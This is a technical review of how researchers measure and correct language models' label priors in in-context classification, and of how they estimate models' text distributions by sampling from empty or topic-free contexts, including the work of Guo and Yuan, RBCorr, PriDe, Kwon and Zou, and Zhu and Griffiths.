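Why did the placeholders do so much worse? In the 38 most extreme collapses, the null reading always leaned in the right direction, but it was often too small. Guo and Yuan divide the null reading by the average log-odds on the real inputs and call the result the prior share:

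$$\text{prior share} = \frac{|\text{log-odds of the null reading}|}{|\text{mean log-odds on real inputs}|}$$

Suppose the real inputs have log-odds between 4 and 8, with a mean of 6, and the null reading is 3, so the prior share is 0.5. Subtracting 3 leaves every input between 1 and 5, so the model still gives them all the same label. The placeholder correction repaired none of the 18 cases with a share below 0.55, but it repaired four of the five with a share of at least 0.8. On "circle" and "square", the share was 0.95 for Llama-3, and the correction lowered the proportion of "circle" answers from 100% to 49%. For iLLaDA, the share was 0.61, and the proportion of "circle" answers stayed at 100%.

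The null reading and the readings on real inputs have the same context and therefore the same label prior. The gap between them must then come from evidence, by the algebra for null inputs. Either the placeholders count as evidence for "square" or the reviews count on average as evidence for "circle", and we can't determine which from the prior share.

The gap between the methods was wider with four labels than with two. Among 894 collapsed settings in the news experiment, the batch mean repaired 824 and the placeholders only 49. With four labels, a null reading has to get three numbers roughly right at once, instead of the one number required with two labels.

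For the diffusion models, Guo and Yuan also applied the placeholder correction during generation, adjusting the label scores before each pass. This repaired only 4 of 96 settings, although many were already healthy. In one healthy setting, the correction overshot, and the share of "safe" answers fell from 60% to 23%.

### Yes-no and multiple-choice questions

*RBCorr* tests 12 open models from the Falcon3, Gemma3 and Llama 3.1 families. Its correction resembles the batch mean, but it averages the log-probabilities over 100 labelled questions, chosen so that each answer option is correct equally often. This removes the effect of the class mix but requires labels.

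The paper compares this correction with those based on placeholders and the batch mean, using the two smallest Llama models. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the datasets of each type, and the change in percentage points under each correction. Every dataset was balanced, and each prompt had two demonstrations.

| Model and task | No correction | Placeholders | Batch mean | Labelled questions |
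|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, yes-no (4 datasets) | 69.5 | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Base, entailment (2) | 49.1 | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Base, multiple choice (4) | 60.7 | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Instruct, yes-no | 81.7 | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
| Instruct, entailment | 56.6 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Instruct, multiple choice | 64.6 | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

For the base model, the placeholder correction helped a lot on the first two types of task but did serious damage on the third. The damage is easiest to see on the social science questions. The paper measures bias as the distance between the model's answers and a uniform distribution over A, B, C and D, which ranges from 0 to 0.75 for a model that always picks the same letter. The base model started at 0.038, so it had almost no preference among the letters. The correction raised its bias to 0.386 and lowered its accuracy by 14 points, because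 the model had a strong preference on placeholder inputs that it didn't have on real questions.

The prompt may be the reason. Its two demonstrations have the answers C and B. If the third question is only "N/A", the model has no options to compare and may repeat one of those letters. Dividing by that reading would penalise C and B on every real question, where the model was using the content of the options and needed no correction. This explanation is a guess, because the paper doesn't publish the null readings.

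On entailment, the models tended to over-predict "1", the label for a neutral pair, even though the two demonstrations were labeled "0" and "2". This is the opposite of majority label bias. The models may also treat a pair containing "N/A" as neutral. If so, the bias measured on the placeholder happens to match the bias on real inputs, and the correction helps.

The instruction-trained model had less to gain from any correction. Across the 12 models, larger and instruction-trained versions generally spread their answers more evenly before correction.

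*RBCorr* also tests whether the offsets carry over from one setting to another. If a model had a single default preference for "No" over "Yes", an offset measured on one yes-no dataset should work on another. The paper counts a transfer as successful if it keeps at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 22% of the transfers between datasets met this strict criterion, and only 10% of those between models of the same family or between prompt formats. An offset from another dataset still raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average. But an offset from another prompt format, with the same model and questions, gave no average gain and slightly increased the bias, which suggests that an offset measured under one prompt is a poor description of the model in general.

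### Averaging over label orders

A different way to estimate a lean is to change the order of the labels. PriDe, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024 for multiple-choice questions, takes a few real inputs, runs each of them with the answers in different orders, and averages the probability of each position. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* applies it to ordered labels such as the five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". The model answers with a number from 1 to 5. In the natural order, 1 stands for "very negative", and in the reversed order it stands for "very positive". With N inputs, the estimated preference for the number k is

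$$\text{prior}(k) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{x}\left[P(k \mid x, \text{natural}) + P(k \mid x, \text{reversed})\right]$$

(The paper's formula shows a maximum here, but its text describes an average.) The correction divides the probability of each number by this estimate.

With two labels, this solves the batch mean's problem with unbalanced classes. Suppose most of the reviews are positive, so that an unbiased model gives "positive" an average probability of 0.8. The label 2 then averages 0.8 when it stands for "positive" and 0.2 after the reversal, when it stands for "negative". Its overall average is 0.5, so PriDe changes nothing, whereas the batch-mean correction would lower the probability of "positive".

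The same cancellation removes any preference the model has for the class "positive", whichever number stands for it, so PriDe estimates only the preference for a number or position. With five labels, two orders are not enough to isolate that preference, because the number 3 stands for "neutral" in both. A high average for 3 may mean that the model favours the number or that many of the reviews are neutral.

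The paper compares PriDe with the placeholder correction on Qwen3-8B, using five datasets and three sets of demonstrations. PriDe uses ten unlabelled inputs. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes when the label order is reversed. The table gives changes in percentage points, with standard deviations.

| Correction | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
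| PriDe | +0.9 (± 1.3) | +0.7 (± 1.5) |
| Placeholder | −2.9 (± 4.7) | +3.3 (± 4.6) |

Neither correction made the answers more consistent. The spread is larger than the average change in every cell, so I wouldn't conclude from this that PriDe is better. *RBCorr* compares its correction with PriDe on four Llama 2 models, using PriDe's published results. Each method reduced the bias more than the other on two of the models. Averaging over real inputs seems to work about equally well whether a researcher balances the classes by choosing the questions or by permuting the answers.

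### Skewed decisions about server logs

*TriCalRAG* uses the corrections to test what causes skewed answers. Two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-Small-22B, had to decide whether five lines from a computer log contained an anomaly. They judged 150 incidents from each of four log collections, and half of the incidents were anomalies. The prompts contained either no examples, two fixed examples, or three similar labelled incidents that a search program had retrieved. The paper calls a setting degenerate if the model reports an anomaly in fewer than 15% or more than 85% of the incidents.

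| Prompt | No correction | Placeholders | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Two fixed examples | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Retrieved examples | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Total degenerate | 11 of 24 | 10 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

Retrieved examples removed the skew, unlike the two corrections. The paper takes this as evidence that retrieval does something other than correct a fixed preference for one label. That may be true, since three similar incidents with their correct answers give the model useful information. But a fixed preference could still exist even though the corrections failed, because Guo and Yuan's results show that a null reading can have the right direction and still be too small to rebalance the answers.

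The batch mean's failure is harder to explain, because the incidents were balanced and the same correction rebalanced all 45 cases in Guo and Yuan's test. The distribution of scores may have been lopsided. If nine incidents in ten have log-odds of 5 and the tenth has −5, the mean is 4, and subtracting it still leaves 90% of the incidents classed as anomalies. The offset may also have come from the wrong batch. An average over all four log collections would leave each of them skewed if the bias differs between them. *TriCalRAG* doesn't specify how it formed the batches or whether it averaged probabilities or log-probabilities, so the conflict between the two results remains unexplained.

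The leans do differ between collections, at least in two other models that the paper tested without corrections. Given no examples, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5 both reported too many anomalies in the BGL and Thunderbird logs (82% to 92% of incidents) and too few in HDFS and OpenStack (11% to 39%). A single placeholder reading cannot correct leans in opposite directions, and without examples a placeholder gives only one reading, because only the log lines differ between prompts and replacing them with "N/A" makes the prompts identical. Random words from each collection could in principle correct its lean, because they would carry its vocabulary.

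### What the methods need from the model

All of these corrections need the probability of every label for every input. *RBCorr* therefore limits its method to models whose token probabilities are available. Some services return only the most probable tokens (the ordinal study kept the top 20), so the probability of an unlikely label may be missing.

If a service returns only text, a researcher can still measure a lean by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. *RBCorr* mentions this option and warns that it may be less precise. The standard error of log-odds from n answers, when the true probability is p, is roughly

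$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

With 100 answers, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.2 if p is 0.5, which is good enough for most purposes. If p is 0.99, it is 1.0, and there is a 37% chance that all 100 answers are the same, which gives no finite estimate. Applying the correction also requires sampling many answers for each test input, because a single answer of "Positive" doesn't show whether the review was close to the threshold.

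Computation is a problem even with full access if the demonstrations change from one input to the next, as retrieved examples do. Each input then has its own context and needs its own null reading, so using three placeholders means running the model four times per input instead of once. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* describes the computation needed for such separate estimates as prohibitive, and notes that ignoring the changes in context can hurt performance.

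### Models that reason before answering

Models that write out their reasoning first complicate the measurement further. The token after "Sentiment:" is then the start of the reasoning, not a label. The probability of a label is an average over all the reasoning texts r that the model might write:

$$P(y \mid x, C) = \sum_r P(r \mid x, C)\, P(y \mid r, x, C)$$

Nobody can compute this sum, so estimating the prior from a null input again requires sampling answers and counting them. The null input may also become more informative, because a model that reasons about "N/A" can conclude that the review is missing and choose "neutral" for that reason.

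These studies provide indirect evidence on such models. In the ordinal study, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B was 3 points more accurate than the ordinary version, but its flip rate under reversed labels was 9 points higher. It was also about 20 points less sensitive to the position of the demonstrations in the prompt. The study's standard settings limit each response to 32 tokens, so the thinking version had hardly any room to think unless the researchers raised that limit. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, by contrast, found almost no sensitivity to position in models that reason at length.

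The ordinal study also tested ten larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through an online service. When the service was set to choose the most probable token, reversing the label order changed 8.5% to 19.5% of their answers. With random sampling, all ten models changed more answers when the labels were reversed than when the same prompt was repeated, but the difference was statistically significant for only six. The other four were two DeepSeek V4 models, Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.7-Plus. These four also produced the most hidden text before their one-character answers, averaging 156 to 512 tokens, although the prompt asked for only a label. Two runs of the same prompt disagreed on 7.5% to 16% of inputs for these models, and this noise could hide a real lean. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 126 hidden tokens, but its runs disagreed on only 4.5% of inputs, so hidden reasoning doesn't always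 make answers unstable.

Reading a model's reasoning can't replace measuring its answers. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias in five models, found cases in which the reasoning was logically correct but the answer was still biased. Gender bias differs from a preference for a label name, but testing a reasoning model on content-free or empty inputs would face the same difficulty, because a sensible explanation for choosing "neutral" doesn't show how much the explanation influenced the choice.

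## Sampling text from an empty context

All the measurements so far concern labels in a prompt. In unconditional sampling, a base model instead generates whole texts from only its start token, and a researcher counts how many cover each topic. This avoids distortion from a null input, but the counts have other problems and may have little to do with label priors.

### From samples to shares

The model starts with only the start token, then samples and appends one token at a time until it produces its end token or the text reaches a length limit. The researcher collects many texts this way, assigns each to a topic, and calculates each topic's share of the texts.

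The texts are independent draws, so the standard error of a share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true share and n the number of texts. With 1,000 texts and a true share of 5%, it is about 0.7 percentage points, so most estimates will fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. Halving the error takes four times as many texts. Rare topics may not appear at all. If a model writes about beekeeping in one text out of 1,000, a sample of 1,000 texts has a 37% chance of containing none.

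OpenAI published unprompted samples from GPT-2 in 2019, and other researchers soon used such samples to study the model. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) generated many texts from GPT-2 and searched them for memorised passages. Later work used unprompted samples to estimate what a model's training data contained.

In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) sampled text from 92 open base models, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, to estimate what the models were trained on, because few developers release their full training data. They generated 5,000 to 10,000 texts per model from only the start token (or the end token, if a model had no start token). Another language model sorted the texts into web pages, code, books, reference works and academic writing. The share of web text in the samples had a correlation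 of 0.916 with the share in the actual training data. Finer features of style, such as sentence length, matched less well.

This is good evidence that the samples reflect the training data, but it does not show that the shares are accurate. The correlation would be just as high if the share of web text in every model's samples were exactly half the share in its training data. The reported significance level implies that the comparison covered only about 28 models, presumably those with a documented data mix.

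### What distorts the shares

Sampling settings are the easiest source of error to avoid. Softmax sampling divides the logits by the temperature, so a temperature below 1 makes probable tokens even more probable. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p and discards the rest.

Suppose the first token has a 0.70 probability of starting a news story, 0.25 of starting a recipe and 0.05 of starting a poem. With a top-p of 0.9, the news story and the recipe together reach the limit, so the model will never start a poem. A temperature of 0.7 without top-p would lower the share of poems from 5% to 1.8%. Both settings also affect how every later token is sampled. They often make texts more readable, but an estimate of the model's own distribution needs a temperature of 1 and no top-p.

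The start token causes a less obvious problem. It marks the opening of a document, so the samples estimate shares of documents, whereas developers usually report shares of tokens. Suppose half of a corpus's tokens come from books of 100,000 tokens and half from web pages of 1,000 tokens. The corpus then has 100 web pages for every book, and a model that reproduces it perfectly will start a book in only about 1% of its samples. (If the developers cut the books into short pieces and put a start token before each, the share will be much higher.)

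Memorised text and repetition make the counts harder to interpret. A notice that appeared thousands of times in the training data may recur often in the samples. These copies are part of the model's distribution, so deleting them would bias the estimate, but 50 copies of one cookie notice don't show a general lean towards privacy law. A model can also get stuck repeating one phrase until it reaches the length limit. If the researcher counts tokens rather than texts, a few such samples can make up most of a topic's count.

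Scores for individual texts do not reveal such repetition across a sample. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, replaced a growing share of a sample with copies of a single text. The variety of tokens within each text, a standard measure, did not change, and perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the texts, improved.

Finally, the classifier makes mistakes, and these matter most for rare topics. Let t be a topic's true share, s the proportion of its texts that the classifier recognises, and f the proportion of other texts that it assigns to the topic by mistake. The measured share is

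$$s\,t + f(1-t)$$

With s at 90% and f at 2%, a true share of 25% is measured as 24%, but a true share of 0.5% is measured as 2.4%, and most of the texts counted under that topic are errors. Drawing more samples reduces random error but doesn't correct this one. When a person checked Liu and colleagues' classifier on 300 documents, Cohen's kappa was 0.746, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

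### Sixteen assistants and 36 openings

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, studied newer and larger models, but neither the models nor the prompts fit the definition of unconditional sampling. All 16 models had received post-training as assistants, reasoning models or a hybrid of the two. Instead of an empty context, each text began with one of 36 openings that name no topic. These came in six styles:

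| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversational | "Actually," |
| Step-by-step reasoning | "Let's break this down." |
| Statement | "I want to talk about something." |
| Question | "Shall we explore something?" |
| Expository | "This article presents" |
| Punctuation only | "?" |

Kwon and Zou had each of 16 models generate 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens, for a total of 256,000. They left out the chat template. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0 with a top-p of 0.9, which excluded the rarest continuations. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the 16 models, then classified the texts by topic, and they dropped the 3.8% that it labelled "unknown" or failed to label.

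The texts covered many subjects, including law, archaeology and fashion, but the four model families differed a lot. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of models.

| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 2 | 51.7 | under 0.05 | 68.2 |
| Qwen | 7 | 22.7 | 2.6 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9 | 4.6 | 56.4 |
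| Llama | 5 | under 19.9 | 1.9 | 27.6 |

Programming made up 27.1% of GPT-OSS's texts and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent topic was literature, at 9.1%, followed by psychology (7.6%) and philosophy (6.7%). Qwen often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect were common in its training data. The differences were large enough that a simple classifier identified the model family from a single text 80.4% of the time, and the exact model 49.6% of the time.

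GPT-OSS-120B's labels could have been biased towards its own family's topics, so Kwon and Zou had Claude 4.5 Opus and a Gemini 2.5 model relabel about an eighth of the texts. Under all three labellers, programming and mathematics together made up more than 50% of GPT-OSS's texts. The labellers agreed on the exact topic of only 63.3% of the texts, often because one chose medicine and another biology, or one computer science and another mathematics. The large gaps between families are therefore reliable, but a difference of a point or two between neighbouring topics may depend on the labeller.

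### The openings are not empty

An opening that names no topic can still favour one, just as a null input can favour a label. Suppose that 5% of a model's texts are mathematical, and that "Let's think step by step." is ten times as probable at the start of a mathematical text as at the start of any other. Then 34% of the texts that begin this way will be mathematical.

An appendix to the paper shows this effect. Mathematics and programming were consistently among the most common topics after conversational, step-by-step and punctuation-only openings, but expository openings such as "This study analyzes" led to more medicine and biology. The published shares are averages over the six styles, so they depend on weighting each style equally. For example, if medicine made up 20% of the texts after expository openings and 2% after the others, its overall share would be 5%, compared with 2% if the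 expository openings were left out.

Kwon and Zou also tested whether the choice of openings within each style matters. They repeatedly split the 36 openings into two halves, each with three openings from every style, and compared the halves' topics using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The average for GPT-OSS was 0.075, which they consider low. However, the divergence between the two GPT-OSS models is only 0.06, and both comparisons have about 16,000 texts on each side. Using different openings of the same styles therefore changed the topics slightly more than switching from the 120-billion-parameter model to the 20-billion-parameter one. The openings are adequate for comparing model families but not closely related models.

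The experiment also cannot separate the effects of pre-training from those of post-training. Kwon and Zou suggest that mathematics and programming ranked in the top five for every family because developers include a lot of both in the training data. For a reasoning model like GPT-OSS, many of the mathematics and programming texts could instead come from post-training exercises. Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 all have public base versions, so a researcher could repeat the experiment on those and compare the results with the original ones to estimate the effect of post-training.

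### Loops and competence

The model fell into a loop in 6.8% of the texts. Kwon and Zou counted a loop if a phrase of at least ten characters appeared five or more times in a row and the repetition took up at least 5% of the text. More than 96% of the loops continued to the length limit. Before assigning topics, Kwon and Zou truncated each looping text where the loop began, so the loops did not affect the topic shares.

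Loops were rare in DeepSeek (1.9% of texts) and most common in Qwen (10.3%). Many of GPT-OSS's loops consisted of formatting, such as the marks that open a code block. About a quarter of Qwen's and GPT-OSS's loops contained polite phrases like "let me know", a trace of assistant training in texts that had no user. One of Llama's loops included links to a real person's Facebook and Instagram accounts, and both links worked in January 2026.

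The topic shares don't measure how good a model is at each topic. GPT-OSS wrote about law in less than 0.2% of its texts, the lowest share of the four families, but Kwon and Zou say that it does not necessarily do worse on legal benchmarks. They cite a benchmark but give no scores, so this is more an observation than a result. It is plausible, though, because a legal question in the prompt makes legal text probable even if the model rarely writes about law unprompted.

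### What a chat template changes

Kwon and Zou omitted the chat template because, when "Let's think step by step." was placed inside one, the models often replied by asking what the user wanted to think about. Counting topics would then mostly measure how assistants respond to unclear requests.

Templates also reduce variety when the request is clear. Kwon and Zou had 14 models complete "Write a metaphor about time." 50 times each, with and without the template. Most answers with the template called time a river or a weaver, while those without it also called time a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. *The Price of Format* (2025) likewise found that chat templates significantly reduce the range of meanings and topics in the output of instruction-trained models. An assistant's narrow range of answers may therefore come from the template, and the same model may have a much broader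 distribution without it.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the start token and sampled text from it. The first three texts were the title of a medical trial, an essay on the origins of Cinderella and a Python program. These look like pre-training documents, even though the model had been through post-training.

Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, found different behavior in a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is a Llama model further trained on written-out reasoning. Texts sampled from it often contained "Wait", the word it uses when correcting itself, although there was no problem to solve. Post-training can change the text distribution even in an empty context, so sampling from an assistant does not reliably recover its base model's distribution.

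Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, used part of the template on purpose. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the markers that open a user's turn. The model then wrote a plausible user request, and Xu and colleagues fed this back to it to get a reply. They generated 4 million requests in this way to train other models. In the set from the 70-billion-parameter model, more than half of the requests were for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. (The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3-Instruct did the sorting.)

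These shares are the model's estimate of what users ask for. They are not comparable with Kwon and Zou's topic shares, because the markers make a question to an assistant far more probable than a novel or a log file. It is unclear how the model learned to write requests. Many developers train assistants only on the replies, and Marek and colleagues warn that such models may be unable to write user prompts. Xu and colleagues report good requests even from models trained this way, and suggest that the models implicitly memorised the distribution of requests.

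### Testing the samples by preventing forgetting

Marek and colleagues and Bansal and Sanghavi sampled from an empty context for a practical reason. Training a model on a new task often damages its older abilities. One remedy is to penalise the new model $P_{\text{new}}$ for moving away from the old model $P_{\text{old}}$, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence over whole texts:

$$D(P_{\text{old}} \,\|\, P_{\text{new}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{old}}}\left[\log P_{\text{old}}(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{old}}}\left[\log P_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

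The first term depends only on the old model, so training cannot change it. The developer can reduce the divergence just by raising the new model's probability for texts that the old model writes unprompted, which is done by mixing such texts into the training data.

Bansal and Sanghavi trained OLMo-1B, a base model, on maths problems. The table gives its average score on general tasks it could already do to some extent, and its accuracy on GSM8K, the set of maths problems they wanted it to get better at.

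| Training data | Earlier tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Mathematics only | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| With part of the original training data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
| With the model's own answers to the maths problems | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| With unprompted samples | 28.2 | 29.3 |

The unprompted samples prevented most of the loss while barely weakening the new skill. This doesn't show that they represent the model's distribution accurately, because the method worked about equally well with distorted samples. The average on the earlier tasks was 27.4 at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0, and 27.0 at 1.2. A temperature of 0.6 makes rare texts much rarer, so if the result depended on sampling texts in accurate proportions, the average should have been lower at 0.6 than at 1.0. Bansal and Sanghavi also used a top-p of 0.95 throughout, which removes some texts altogether.

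Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and penalised changes in its next-token probabilities on other texts. They likewise found that the penalty protected the model's general knowledge equally well whether those texts were unprompted samples or documents from another developer's training data. Broad coverage of ordinary text seems to be enough to prevent forgetting, so preventing it is not evidence for precise topic proportions, such as 9% of a model's texts being about literature rather than 5%.

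### Eliciting a prior by repeated inference

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, estimate a prior for a specific question without using a null input. Their method comes from psychology, where researchers have used it on people. They estimate GPT-4's prior for how long men live as follows.

1. Tell the model a man's current age and have it predict his age at death.
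2. Draw a new current age at random between 1 and the predicted age at death.
3. Give the model the new age, and repeat.

Each prediction combines the evidence in the prompt with the model's background expectations. Over many rounds, the influence of the first age fades and the predictions settle into a distribution. If the model samples its answers from a Bayesian posterior, that distribution is the prior. To see why, suppose that a hypothesis h already follows the prior P(h). Draw data d from P(d | h), then a new hypothesis h′ from P(h′ | d). The probability of h′ is

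$$\sum_d P(h' \mid d)\sum_h P(d \mid h)\,P(h) = \sum_d P(h' \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h')$$

so the next hypothesis follows the prior too.

In an invented example with film reviews, the model's prior for "Positive" is 0.8, and the word "loved" appears in 90% of positive reviews and 30% of negative ones. A researcher starts with "Negative", shows the model a review drawn from that class, records the model's label, and draws the next review from the class the model chose. The probability that the label is "Positive" is 0.53 after one round, 0.71 after two and 0.77 after three, and it converges to the prior of 0.8 even though every review is informative.

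The method breaks down if the model always gives its most probable answer instead of sampling. In the example, it would answer "Positive" whenever it saw "loved" and "Negative" otherwise. The chain would leave "Positive" 10% of the time and "Negative" 30% of the time, so it would spend 75% of its rounds on "Positive". This share would be the same for any prior between 0.25 and 0.875, so the result would reveal almost nothing about the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines stochastic and deterministic decisions in language models and proposes a way to detect which pattern a model follows.

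The researcher also has to supply a P(d | h) that matches the model's own. Drawing a random age between 1 and the age at death is reasonable for a man met at a random point in his life. For film reviews, the researcher would need texts from each class, and real reviews may differ from the model's distribution of positive or negative reviews.

Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds for each question, at temperature 1. By their statistical test, predictions of lifespans settled after two rounds and predictions of film earnings after 11, which left almost no later rounds to check that the film predictions stayed stable. The elicited distributions generally resembled those from experiments with people, though Zhu and Griffiths could compare them only by eye because the human data were available only as plots. People tend to overestimate how long pharaohs reigned, and GPT-4's distribution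 was more realistic.

Zhu and Griffiths ran a stricter check by testing whether the elicited prior predicts GPT-4's answers to new questions about how strongly a protein affects a gene. For proteins that activate a gene, predictions from the elicited prior had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's answers, against 0.85 for a uniform prior. For proteins that suppress a gene, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the elicited prior had a slightly larger typical error (0.27 against 0.26). These results only weakly support the elicited prior, because the uniform prior did almost as well.

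### Do text shares predict label priors?

None of these experiments compares a model's text shares with its label priors. In principle, the two can be almost unrelated. A label prior describes what follows a particular context:

$$P(y \mid C) = \frac{P(C, y)}{\sum_{y'} P(C, y')}$$

Here P(C, y) is the probability that a text opens with the context C and continues with the label y. In a classification prompt, C includes the part of the template before the answer, and the formula leaves the average over possible inputs implicit. A prompt with four labelled reviews might open one text in a trillion. The other texts determine the topic shares but do not appear in this formula.

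A model's unprompted text may be related to its lean towards particular answers in a prompt, because the same training data shape both. Liu and colleagues found that features of a model's unprompted texts, such as the proportion that resembles web pages, help to predict its benchmark scores. But benchmark scores measure accuracy, not a lean towards one answer. Evidence from GPT-3 and the newer models Guo and Yuan tested is mixed on whether word frequency predicts a model's lean.

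A direct test would sample 10,000 texts from each of several base models and classify them by the topics of a news dataset. The researcher would then measure each model's label prior for the same topics by averaging its label probabilities over a balanced set of articles in a fixed prompt. If models that write more about sport also lean more towards "Sports", the share of texts on a topic helps predict the label prior. Comparing topics within one model would be less informative, because "Sports" may simply be a more common word than "Business". Repeating the test with other names for the same topics, such as "Athletics" and "Commerce", would show whether any correlation depends on the choice of label words.
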